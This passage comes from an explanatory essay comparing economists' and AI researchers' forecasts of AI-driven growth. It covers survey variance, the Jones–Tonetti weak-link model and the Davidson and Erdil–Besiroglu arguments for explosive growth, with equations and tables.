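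The published forecasts follow this pattern. Acemoglu's low estimate assumes limited AI. The model by Korinek and Suh in Cunningham's list assumes AI can do all human work within 20 years, and growth in that model reaches about 18% a year. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* contrasts Acemoglu with Korinek in the same way, and the first of its three explanations for the gap is disagreement about which jobs AI can automate.

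Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by splitting up the variance of their respondents' forecasts, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes spread. They first fitted a bell curve to each person's percentiles for GDP growth. Respondents had given percentiles only for the overall forecast and the rapid scenario, so the researchers inferred the mean and variance for the other two scenarios combined. They then pooled the results and divided the total variance into four parts. The shares for economists are:

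| Source of variance in GDP growth forecasts | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between people about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between people about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% |

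Most of the spread in the forecasts comes from individual economists' own uncertainty. Economists disagree with each other almost entirely about how much the economy would grow at a given level of AI. In the forecasts for 2025–2029, this disagreement accounts for more than 50 times as much variance as disagreement about AI progress.

This result depends heavily on how much difference respondents expect rapid progress to make. From the equations in the paper, the last row of the table equals

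(expected growth under rapid progress − expected growth otherwise)² × variance of people's probabilities for rapid progress

In economists' forecasts for 2025–2029, the gap in expected growth between scenarios works out to about one percentage point. If the gap were ten points and they disagreed just as much about the odds, the variance from that disagreement would be a hundred times as large and would exceed that from their present disagreement about growth within a scenario. The paper gives a hypothetical example of the same effect. Two forecasters expect growth of 8% and 6% under rapid progress, and about 2% otherwise, but they put the odds of rapid progress at 40% and 10%. Disagreement about the odds accounts for 11% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within the scenarios accounts for 3%.

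Karger and colleagues are therefore probably right about the people they surveyed, most of whom expect even very capable AI to add only a point or two to growth. Among people who expect explosive growth from AI that can do most work, the odds of getting such AI would matter far more. Some AI experts forecast growth much higher than 10%, but the researchers capped it at 10% in the pooled distributions to stop outliers from dominating the variance. The cap reduces both the difference between scenarios and the disagreement within the rapid one, so its effect on the comparison is unclear.

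Some of the disagreement that looks economic could also be about AI. Respondents may have imagined different AI abilities under the same scenario label, and combining the slow and moderate scenarios hides disagreement about which is more likely. Economists' median forecasts for those two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points in 2025–2029, so combining them probably matters little.

The different interpretations of the rapid scenario may matter more. Karger and colleagues consider this a minor problem because respondents who departed from the description mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. But those respondents were forecasting growth for an economy that still needs people for much of its physical work, so the survey is weaker evidence about what would happen if machines could do both cognitive and physical work.

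The questionnaire displayed past growth prominently, which may have pulled the forecasts towards familiar rates. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have relied on it too much. Respondents may also have found it hard to take the rapid scenario literally. Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, writes that he worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people do. He now thinks that "things would go bananas" if this happened, and that it might.

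### A second panel and the views of company leaders

In February 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a separate group that answers monthly surveys about AI, answered a shorter version of the questions. LEAP had more AI specialists than the main survey and included computer scientists. Karger and colleagues found that its members considered rapid progress more likely. The median probability among LEAP's economists was 20%, compared with 10% among economists in the main survey. Among its AI experts it was 23%, compared with 15%. The later dates may explain part of the difference, but the panel also consisted of different people.

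Growth forecasts differed much less. The median for 2025–2029 was 2.5% among economists in both surveys. This follows from their other answers. Economists in the main survey expect growth to be only 1.3 percentage points higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, so moving ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid would raise expected growth by 0.13 percentage points.

LEAP's economists expected economic growth of 3% in the late 2040s overall, and 4% under rapid progress. For the rapid scenario, the median forecast was 6% among its AI experts and 5.5% among its computer scientists, and a quarter of the AI experts expected more than 11%.

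Earlier polls used less specific questions. In a 2025 poll by the Clark Center, which regularly surveys prominent American economists, most agreed on the direction of AI's effect on productivity but were uncertain about its size, according to Karger and colleagues.

Some people in the AI industry expect faster growth than the survey's AI experts do. Karger and colleagues recruited research and engineering staff from AI companies, so the forecasts may not represent the views of the companies' leaders. The leaders they quote made predictions about jobs. Sam Altman of OpenAI expects "whole classes of jobs" to disappear while AI creates unprecedented wealth. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested in 2025 that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within five years. The economists' median unemployment forecast for 2030 is 6% even in the rapid scenario, and the AI experts' median for 2050 is 8%. Amodei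 therefore thinks unemployment could rise much higher and sooner than either group expects, although an unemployment rate does not by itself imply a particular growth rate.

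## Jones and Tonetti: growth limited by the tasks people still do

Some economists in the survey expected even very capable AI to add little to growth because human labour would remain a bottleneck in parts of the economy. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, growth economists at Stanford University, built a model around that idea in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) and fitted it to American data going back to 1950. They simulate two futures. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. The paper is still a draft, and they have changed the numbers several times in 2026. These results come from the 29 March version.

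### From Baumol's cost disease to weak links

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that some kinds of work barely become more productive. A string quartet still needs four players and half an hour to perform a piece, as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker now produces many times as much. Concert halls must pay enough to keep musicians from leaving for other jobs, so concerts get more expensive compared with manufactured goods. The same happens in teaching and nursing. If people keep buying these services, spending shifts towards them, as it does towards care homes in the OECD team's model. Growth in the whole economy then slows towards the pace of its slowest-improving parts, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

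In 1993 Michael Kremer applied similar reasoning to single products, which one bad component can ruin. His "O-ring" model is named after the rubber seals that became brittle in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) compares the idea to a car that can go no faster than its most fragile part allows.

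Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the argument to AI in 2019. They treated AI as the latest stage of a long process in which machines take over one task after another. In their model, growth can become explosive if AI takes over all the work of producing goods and ideas, but leaving a few tasks to people may prevent it. They assumed a fixed timetable for automation and held constant how good machines and people are at each task. Jones and Tonetti let machines and people improve at different rates, and firms in their model automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person.

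Computers are Jones and Tonetti's main example of a technology limited by weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer gives its user 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s. Nobody has become 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide what to calculate. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine and the internet. Jones concedes that growth may instead have stayed steady because each of these inventions prevented a slowdown.

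### What unlimited productivity would be worth

Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at some tasks and changes nothing else. To see how much output rises, divide all tasks into those AI takes over, with output X, and the rest, with output R. Write σ for the elasticity of substitution between tasks and p for (1 − σ)/σ, which is positive when σ is below one. Total output Y then follows from

1/Y^p = a/X^p + b/R^p

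where a and b are constants that reflect how important each group is. In a competitive market, each group's share of total costs equals its share of the right-hand side. If the automated tasks account for a share s of costs, the remaining tasks contribute (1 − s)/Y^p. When X becomes infinite, its term disappears and only that contribution is left:

1/(new Y)^p = (1 − s)/(old Y)^p

Rearranging gives the gain:

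new Y / old Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which makes the exponent about 0.43. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by 0.9%. A more ambitious example is AI that does all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. Labour earns about two thirds of GDP, and they assign half of that to cognitive work, so s is one third. The formula gives a gain of 19%, though the draft reports 18%.

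The result varies a great deal with σ:

| σ | Software (2% of GDP) | Cognitive work (a third of GDP) | Half of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% | 700% |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |

These are one-time gains in the level of output, but they are not all small. A 19% gain spread over ten years would add about 1.75 points a year to growth, more than in most forecasts based on counting tasks. The formula also treats displaced workers as idle, and output would rise further if they moved to the remaining tasks.

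At σ = 0.3, doubling the output of all cognitive work raises GDP by 14%, and even unlimited further improvement on the same tasks adds only about five percentage points more. Under these assumptions, growth over several decades has to come from machines taking over additional tasks.

### How much automation contributed after 1950

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a firm switches from a worker to a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The saving comes later, as the machine improves and the worker hardly does. This leads to a simple equation:

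TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' improvement − people's improvement)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and everything else that raises productivity, such as better products. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, the numbers are approximately

1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%

Machines' productivity on their tasks therefore grew 3.6 points a year faster than people's. The gap was at least 3.2 points in each of five industries, and it was 9.5 in computers.

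Jones and Tonetti cannot observe the baseline directly, so they estimate it from growth in output per worker, which was 2.3% a year after adjusting for labour's share of income. They then subtract the growth that came from workers concentrating on fewer tasks as machines took over the others. Each year machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks people still did, which at σ = 0.3 accounts for 2.4 points of growth and leaves a baseline of about −0.1%.

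They then estimate what would have happened if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. TFP growth up to 2023 would have been at least 87% lower. The machines' tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, instead of rising to 42%, and further improvements would have affected a shrinking share of total costs. This calculation assumes that machines would have improved just as quickly without new tasks, although firms would have had less reason to invest in improving machines.

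Estimates of automation's share of growth also vary with the definition of automation and the version of the work. If only the moment when a firm switches to a machine counts, automation contributed nothing. Jones and Tonetti concluded in their January draft that stopping automation in 1950 would have eliminated essentially all TFP growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

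The weakest input is the automation rate. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to review the literature on each industry, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. For each industry, the tool listed 100 or more essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do. It then estimated how far firms had automated each task at roughly ten-year intervals. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The published prompt for the car industry includes an instruction to consider the fraction of farms that have automated each task, presumably left over from the version for agriculture.

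The results for private business under other assumptions are:

| Assumption | Machines' lead over people, points a year | TFP growth lost if automation had stopped in 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.1 | 2.2 | 57% |
| σ = 0.3 (main estimate) | 3.6 | 87% |
| σ = 0.5 | 6.2 | 134% |
| σ = 0.3, half the automation rate | 0.1 | not given |

The last row is a serious problem for the historical account. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, machines barely improved faster than people did, and nearly all TFP growth came from the baseline. An error that large is possible, since nobody has checked the estimates against an independent count. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key weak link in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to measure how much the answers vary, but repetition would not reveal an error that the model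 makes every time.

### Two simulated futures

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Part of output pays for research, new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and output rises again. They call this loop a flywheel. It makes growth accelerate in both simulations, even though growth has been stable for 150 years.

One simulation extends the historical trend in private business, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person rises from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075. In 2060, incomes are 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant, which is equivalent to about 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year over four decades.

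The other simulation assumes that machines throughout the economy improve 9.5 points a year faster than people, as they did in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and comes close to 10% by 2040. In the equations, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. Jones's slides for a May 2026 talk show faster growth for this case, with successive values of 4.7%, 7.3% and 13%. Growth in the historical case was only about 0.1 points higher than in the March figures.

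The dates in the computer simulation should not be taken literally, because it starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2%, about twice the actual American rate. A more cautious reading is that the model takes roughly 40 years to reach infinity once machines everywhere start improving at the speed the simulation assumes, whenever that happens.

For each simulation, Jones and Tonetti try three assumptions about the last human tasks:

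- Machines eventually take over everything. All income goes to capital and growth explodes.
- People keep 3% of tasks for ever. Growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve, and all income goes to labour. This is Baumol's cost disease in its purest form.
- The human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Capital's share of income settles at a little over a third. Growth explodes in the computer simulation, while in the historical one it heads very slowly towards 19% a year.

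In the historical simulation, the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. People did 19% of tasks in 2023. If machines took over 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, the human share would take more than a century to fall to 3%. The automation rate rises over time in the simulation, so the fall takes somewhat less time. Until then, whether the last 3% can be automated makes almost no difference, because the many other tasks people still do limit output. Growth figures from the next few decades would therefore be little help in predicting which path the economy will follow.

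The long-run rate of 19% is much less reliable than the forecast for 2060. It comes from the formula

long-run growth = Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth, which they set at 1% a year, and Φ measures the strength of the flywheel. Their estimate of Φ is 0.95. At 0.90 the long-run rate would be 9%, and above one there is no steady rate because growth explodes. In the January draft Φ was above one. If the population stopped growing, the formula would give zero. A small revision can therefore turn eventual explosion into eventual stagnation, while incomes in 2060 hardly change.

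### Does σ = 0.3 make tasks too hard to replace?

The evidence for a low σ comes mainly from studies of how easily capital replaces labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of published estimates that puts this elasticity of substitution at 0.3 on average, and two newer studies that find 0.4 to 0.7. They regard such estimates as upper limits for σ because the estimates also include labour that firms replace by automating more tasks, which σ excludes.

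Jones and Tonetti also point to computing's share of income. About 3.7% of private business income went to computers and related equipment before the dot-com boom and 4.3% at its height, but only 3.0% recently, although computing power grew enormously. If cheap computing had easily replaced other inputs, its share should have risen. This is good evidence that the elasticity was below one for computers as people have used them so far, but weaker evidence about AI that can do things no earlier computer could.

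The elasticity of substitution between labour and AI might also change as AI spreads. *AI and Scale* (2026), a working paper on automation with computer vision, derives this elasticity from the costs of training and running a model. In its projection, AI reaches firms with 60% of employment by 2035, and the elasticity falls from above one to below one along the way. AI would then replace labour easily at first and run into weak links later. This result does not contradict Jones and Tonetti's value for σ, which is the elasticity between tasks.

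Jones and Tonetti have lowered their value of σ over successive drafts. An earlier draft, quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity*, uses σ = 0.5 and finds that automating cognitive work raises GDP by 50%. The March version uses 0.3. By July, the version that Peter McCluskey discusses on his blog, Bayesian Investor, used 0.2. That value would also explain the 19% gain that Conversable Economist reports from replacing cognitive labour when it makes up half of all inputs.

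The forecast for the next few decades has moved much less. In the historical simulation, the income gain by 2060 was 19% in January, 13% in March and about 15% in the May slides. The forecast is probably steadier because Jones and Tonetti refit the model to the same past growth each time, so a change in σ also changes their estimates of how fast machines improve. The one-off gains in the earlier table lack this correction, so they are far more sensitive to σ.

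Evidence from firms supports the idea of weak links, at least in the short run. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). People must still decide what to build, test it and approve it before a release, and downloads depend on whether anyone wants the product. With σ at 0.3, a 180% rise in coding would raise releases by 30% if coding made up about half the cost of a release.

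That match does not establish the value of σ. Some of the extra code may have been less useful than what programmers wrote before, so coding activity would overstate the increase in output. Firms may also need several years to reorganise testing and approval around faster coding, as factories did with electric motors, and the gap would narrow after that.

Jones offers radiology as another example. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but the United States now has more radiologists than it did then, and they earn more. Radiologists do more than read scans, so software that helps with one part of the job can make the rest more valuable. Jones expects the opposite for drivers if AI takes over every task in the job. But progress in automating driving has been slow. Self-driving cars completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the American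 military's research agency, more than 20 years ago.

### How quickly could machines take over the remaining tasks?

McCluskey accepts most of Jones and Tonetti's economics but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He attributes nearly all of his disagreement with them to robots. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that they think people will probably do for several more decades, including caring for a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will outperform people at any of these tasks that economic growth requires.

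To reduce the human share of tasks from 19% to 1% within ten years, machines would have to take over about a quarter of the remaining tasks each year. Machines took over about 4% a year in the computer industry and 1.7% in private business. Jones and Tonetti describe their two simulations as extremes, with the likely future somewhere between them, but automation as fast as McCluskey expects is far outside that range.

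He is right that their data could not reveal such a change, because the series end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI had much effect on production. A century of steady automation by specialised machines is a reasonable basis for a forecast only if general-purpose AI follows the same pattern.

But his evidence for a break is mostly about cognitive work. He relies on a chart by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, which shows AI completing longer and longer tasks. He claims that this trend will extend to physical work, arguing that software no longer holds robots back much and that the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering. Two demonstrations of robot dexterity support part of this claim, but they do not show that robots will be as reliable and cheap as a care worker or an electrician by 2030. If AI automates cognitive work long before physical work, the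 economy's gains in the meantime will be large but limited, as in the one-third example.

### Can AI make scarce work less scarce?

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, a response to the January draft, Coey (2026) objects that the model contains little that is specific to AI, though he does not dispute the value of σ. In particular, the model's single stock of ideas improves machines on every task at once, so nobody can direct research at the tasks that limit output. In practice, those tasks would be the most profitable to improve. The historical automation rate already reflects past efforts to do so, but it would underestimate future automation if the rewards grow as fewer human tasks remain.

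Coey also suggests adding "digital workers" that firms can multiply by investing in AI. But machines in the model are already perfect substitutes for people on any task they can do, and firms can already buy more of them. Digital workers would therefore speed up growth mainly if they could do tasks that other machines cannot, which would amount to faster automation.

His point about people and machines sharing a task is harder to answer. Jones and Tonetti assume that either a person or a machine does each task, and that people improve by only 0.5% a year, a figure they chose rather than measured. If a nurse with an AI assistant can care for twice as many patients, a person still does the task, but care becomes less scarce. Growth would then be higher in the decades before full automation, and it would not have to fall to 0.5% even if people kept some tasks permanently.

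McCluskey's further claim that σ stops mattering once human labour no longer limits output is too strong, because σ describes how tasks combine, whoever does them. If energy or land became the scarce input, a low σ would make its scarcity limit output just as much. An energy bottleneck might ease much faster than a labour bottleneck, though, because power plants, unlike people, can be accumulated.

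Jones and Tonetti also assume that research uses the same mix of inputs as the rest of the economy, so AI cannot automate research ahead of other work. Coey thinks this is one reason the model cannot represent AI that improves itself. He admits that proposing changes to the model is much easier than building a model that includes them. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) have built a model that separates software research from other research. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if task automation advances fast enough.

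## Davidson and Epoch AI: the case for growth of 30% a year

Jones and Tonetti's main forecast is modest because in it people keep doing many essential tasks for decades. Davidson, like Erdil and Besiroglu, asks instead how fast the world economy would grow if AI could do nearly everything workers do. All three consider growth above 30% a year a serious possibility, but none is confident that it will happen.

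### What they claim

Davidson wanted to know whether economics gives a strong reason to dismiss transformative AI this century. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated a chance of about 80% that such AI, which would make world output grow by 20% to 30% a year, would arrive by 2100. Davidson found no strong reason to dismiss it, because many standard growth models predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers. To keep the models simple, he imagines "AI robots" that can do any worker's job at a lower cost.

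In his main report, he gives a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time, and more than one third that it then causes explosive growth. Together these make more than 10%. An appendix gives central estimates instead of minimums:

0.45 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.27

The 45% is the chance that by 2080 AI can do any job a top-quality worker could do remotely. Davidson sets the deadline at 2080 because growth might take a few decades to climb to 30%. The 80% is the chance that such AI would tend to produce explosive growth, and the 75% is the chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would stop it. He adds a small chance of explosive growth from other causes and rounds the total to 30%, but warns that on another day he might have said 15% or 60%. He gives a 40% chance that growth in output per person stays below 1.5% a year.

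Erdil and Besiroglu cite Davidson's 30% probability as if it assumed that the AI had arrived, but his figure with that assumption is 60%. They consider such growth "about as likely as not", which they define as 33% to 66%, if AI that can do most or all tasks arrives this century. Their introduction makes the stronger claim that the odds of getting both the AI and the growth are about even. Epoch AI's summary of the paper, *Explosive Growth from AI*, calls the odds "perhaps slightly better than even".

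In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in June 2023, Matt Clancy and Besiroglu defined explosive growth more strictly, as growth per person of at least about 20% a year for at least a decade. That rate is ten times the average of the past century. Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, expects AI to speed up growth but doubts it will do so by that much.

| Forecast | Growth required | Assumes the AI arrives? | Probability |
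|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, main report | world output above 30% a year | yes | over 33% |
| Davidson, appendix | world output per person above 30% a year for over ten years | yes | about 60% |
| Davidson, appendix | the same | no | about 30% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | world output 30% above its earlier peak in some year | yes | 33–66% |
| Besiroglu, 2023 | ten times the past rate for ten years | yes | 65% |
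| Clancy, 2023 | the same | yes | 10–20% |

Most specialists in long-run growth would probably choose lower numbers than any of these. Davidson cites a 2018 survey in which no expert saw even a 10% chance that growth in world output per person would average more than 6% a year until 2100. But the survey included a reminder of twentieth-century growth rates and no information about AI.

### Accelerating growth once firms can make workers

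The first argument is about increasing returns. The condition for hyperbolic growth is λ/φ + β > 1, where λ/φ is the return to research and β is the exponent on accumulable inputs. With λ/φ at 0.32, β has to be above 0.68, which means that doubling every machine and every AI worker, with no new ideas, must raise output by at least 60%. Copying every factory and its workers exactly would raise it by 100%.

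This condition determines the shape of the curve but not its speed. From Erdil and Besiroglu's equations, the growth rate rises with output raised to the power

(λ/φ + β − 1) / (1/φ + β)

If β and λ are both one, the power is about 0.24, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by only 18%. An economy that started at 3% growth would need almost 14 doublings, and more than 120 years, to reach 30%. Explosive growth this century therefore requires a much faster start, and the second argument is the case for one.

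In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond objects that such models rest on a knife edge. If β is slightly below one, growth from accumulating inputs dies out, and if it is slightly above one, output goes to infinity. That is true of a model without research, but with research included, any β above 0.68 is enough for explosive growth, which leaves a wide margin.

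Hammond's stronger argument is that the margin depends on the figure of 0.32, which he expects to fall towards zero as additional researchers achieve less and less. If it fell to 0.1, β would have to exceed 0.9 for growth to accelerate, and a modest role for land or other fixed inputs could then stop the acceleration.

He also doubts that increasing returns in one business carry over to the whole economy. A pizzeria that reinvests its profits may keep getting better at making pizza, but its customers eventually want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza are of limited use in making those. If a growing economy keeps spreading its research over more products, each product improves no faster than before. Davidson examined a model of this kind by the economist Pietro Peretto and found two strange implications. The number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, and a ban on new firms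 would send output to infinity. The model made him only slightly more inclined to expect steady growth.

Finally, Hammond cites Thomas Philippon's finding that TFP rises by a roughly constant amount each year, not a constant percentage, and that major technologies such as electricity occasionally increase that amount. If AI did the same, growth would speed up for a while and then slow again. But Philippon's data come from centuries when all researchers were human, so they are weak evidence about an economy that can build AI researchers.

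### A digital workforce without new technology

The second argument does without new ideas altogether. Erdil and Besiroglu suppose that technology stands still and that people invest a share s of output in AI workers and the machines they use. If adding one AI worker costs c dollars, long-run growth is approximately

growth = 1,262 × s × c^(−0.7)

where 0.3 means 30%. The 0.7 is labour's share of income, and the 1,262 comes from American output, capital and employment in 2019. Growth therefore passes 30% if

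c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

Their estimate of c starts from Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that matching a human brain takes 10^15 calculations a second. At the prices they used, hardware that fast costs about $15,000. A saving rate of 20%, which is ordinary for a Western country, is then just enough. If the brain needs ten times as much computing, which Carlsmith considers possible, people would have to invest their entire income.

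| Cost of one AI worker | Growth at a 20% saving rate | Saving rate needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 | 151% | 4% |
| $15,000 | 30% | 20% |
| $50,000 | 13% | 46% |
| $115,000 | 7% | 83% |
| $150,000 | 6% | 100% |

The $115,000 row adds the price of a robot. Erdil and Besiroglu leave robots out of the calculation but note that an industrial robot for spot welding costs around $100,000. If every AI worker had a robot at that price, the economy would grow far more slowly than 30% a year. But many jobs need no robot, and robot prices would probably fall as production grew.

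The table also ignores wear. If all equipment wore out at 30% a year, a 20% saving rate would only replace what wore out, and output would not grow. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that the saving rate would then have to double to 40%, which some East Asian countries have reached. Such rapid wear is realistic for the computers, since the cost estimate assumes each chip runs for three years. If only the AI workforce wore out that fast, growth would be about 9%.

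Delays in investment also reduce growth. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equations, growth falls from 30% a year to 24% if investment takes a year on average to respond, and to 19% if it takes three, though they describe the reduction as slight.

They estimate that hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, so the same AI worker would cost one sixteenth as much after ten years. Software might also become more efficient than the brain, and firms could copy the best AI worker instead of hiring people of mixed ability. These gains could easily outweigh wear and delay, but a rush to build AI workers would raise the price of chips. They estimate that when they wrote, all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the United States employs.

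It is also unclear who would consume all this output. When a human population doubles, the new people consume much of what they make, but AI workers do not. Ten years of 30% growth would mean about fourteen times as much output for each person. Hammond points out that a rich man with a large car collection still has only 24 hours a day to drive them. Erdil and Besiroglu see some truth in this kind of objection, but reply that giving everyone the living standard of their country's richest residents would multiply output many times over without any new technology. This is a good answer for cars and houses, but less convincing for well-located land and personal attention from other people, on which the rich also spend a lot.

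### Automating most tasks quickly

The third argument holds even if people still do some tasks. If AI makes the other tasks almost free within a few years, the resulting one-time rise in output could be large enough to push growth above 30% a year for a time.

Let f be the share of tasks that AI cannot do and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu assume unlimited output on the automated tasks and find that total output rises by a factor of

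(1/f)^(1/(1 − σ))

With f at 10% and σ at 0.5, that is a hundredfold rise. Jones and Tonetti's weak-link formula, (1/f)^(σ/(1 − σ)), gives only a tenfold rise here. The results differ by a factor of exactly 1/f because the people and equipment that AI replaces stand idle in the weak-link formula, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu move them to the remaining tasks, each of which then gets ten times as many inputs.

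| σ | 90% automated, freed inputs idle | 90% automated, freed inputs move | 75% automated, freed inputs idle | 75% automated, freed inputs move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 18 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 27 | 1.8 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.7 | 215 | 2,150 | 25 | 102 |

The assumption that inputs can move better fits workers with general skills and time to retrain. A displaced accountant can become a care assistant within a year or two. Inputs tied to one use, such as a specialised machine or a surgeon's training, are closer to the weak-link case, and so is the whole economy during the first years of a sudden change. This is a problem for the argument, because explosive growth requires fast automation, and faster automation leaves people less time to move.

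At σ = 0.5, the difficulty doesn't rule out growth of 30% a year. Even a tenfold rise in output would average that rate if it took less than nine years, and a hundredfold rise could take a little over 17. At Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, a rise with idle inputs would have to happen within four years to reach the same rate.

Erdil and Besiroglu take their range for σ, 0.45 to 0.87, from estimates of how easily capital replaces labour. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as upper limits on substitution between tasks, so the lower rows of the table may be too optimistic. The assumption of unlimited output on automated tasks also depends on a great many AI workers, so the costs in the second argument apply here too. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument the least robust of the three.

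### Two later models

Later models add a timetable for automation. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing power they need, and machines take over harder tasks as computing improves. If there is a hardest task, machines eventually do everything, and the economy then grows as fast as people can reinvest output in machines, as in the digital workforce calculation. People keep some of the work if harder tasks always remain. Cunningham lists growth of 18% a year for the 20-year version, which doubles output about every four years but is well short of 30%.

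Epoch AI's GATE model (2025), which Erdil and Besiroglu helped to build, also ties automation to computing power. It accounts for investment delays directly, because investors in the model choose how much to spend on AI and rapid expansion costs them more. The 30 extra points of growth that Cunningham lists for Epoch AI's model still depend on the assumption that more computing power will eventually automate the remaining tasks, including those where the obstacle is a law or a customer who wants a human.

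### Slow automation

If automation raised output 10,000-fold over 80 years, growth would average only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore take seriously the possibility that slow automation prevents explosive growth, but they give it a chance of only 10% to 33%. By their largest plausible estimate, AI that can do everything would need ten billion times as much training computation as AI that noticeably affects the economy. They expect better hardware, better software and more spending to close that gap in 30 to 40 years at the slowest.

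They add that even steady automation ends in a rush. With freed workers moving to the remaining tasks, growth is

growth = (share of remaining tasks automated each year) / (1 − σ)

If AI takes over 1% of the original tasks every year and σ is 0.5, growth is 4% a year when half the tasks are left and 20% when a tenth are left. Growth rises because that 1% makes up a growing share of the tasks that remain.

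But in Jones and Tonetti's estimates, machines seem to have taken over a roughly constant share of the remaining tasks each year. Under the formula, this produces steady growth. Growth surges late only if automation does not slow down as fewer and harder tasks remain.

Clancy makes a similar point without the formula. Machines have long replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and clerks who did calculations by hand. The people they replaced moved to other work, and the rewards for automating the remaining work rose, yet economic growth did not speed up. Besiroglu answers that each earlier machine did a small part of the work and required costly changes to everything around it. An AI system as capable as a person could take over many tasks at once and fit into existing workplaces more easily.

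That is a plausible reason to expect faster adoption, but it applies only to AI that is already very capable. Also, the estimate of 30 to 40 years is for when AI could do the work, and firms might take considerably longer to use it.

Some delays have nothing to do with firms. Clancy notes that crops take time to grow and diseases take time to progress. An AI might also have to learn some jobs as slowly as a human apprentice, because nobody has recorded the necessary data. Besiroglu suggests reducing such delays by running many experiments at once, designing them better and replacing some with simulations. A company could launch a hundred different rockets in one year instead of one a year. This works less well when each test depends on the result of the last, or when researchers need to know how patients are doing ten years after treatment.

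### Regulation

Large training runs need so much hardware that governments can find and restrict them, at least for a while. But Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance that regulation prevents explosive growth at only 10% to 33%. Training gets cheaper every year, so enforcement would need ever more surveillance, and any country that held back would give up wealth and military power. They expect something like nuclear arms control, which has limited the spread of weapons without stopping it. They also cite England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s to keep its industrial technology at home. Smugglers defeated the bans, and Parliament repealed them.

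These examples show how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading abroad. Governments may find it easier to control how people use it at home, since a hospital cannot easily hide that it has replaced its doctors. Such rules could limit growth without covering most of the economy. If they reserved a quarter of tasks for people and σ were 0.3, output would rise about sevenfold, even if workers could move freely between tasks. Over 20 years, that is growth of about 10% a year.

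Davidson argues that one country without such obstacles would be enough to bring world growth to 30% a year, if it were large or kept growing fast for several years. If a country with a quarter of world output grew by 40% a year and the rest of the world by 3%, world growth would reach 30% after about seven years.

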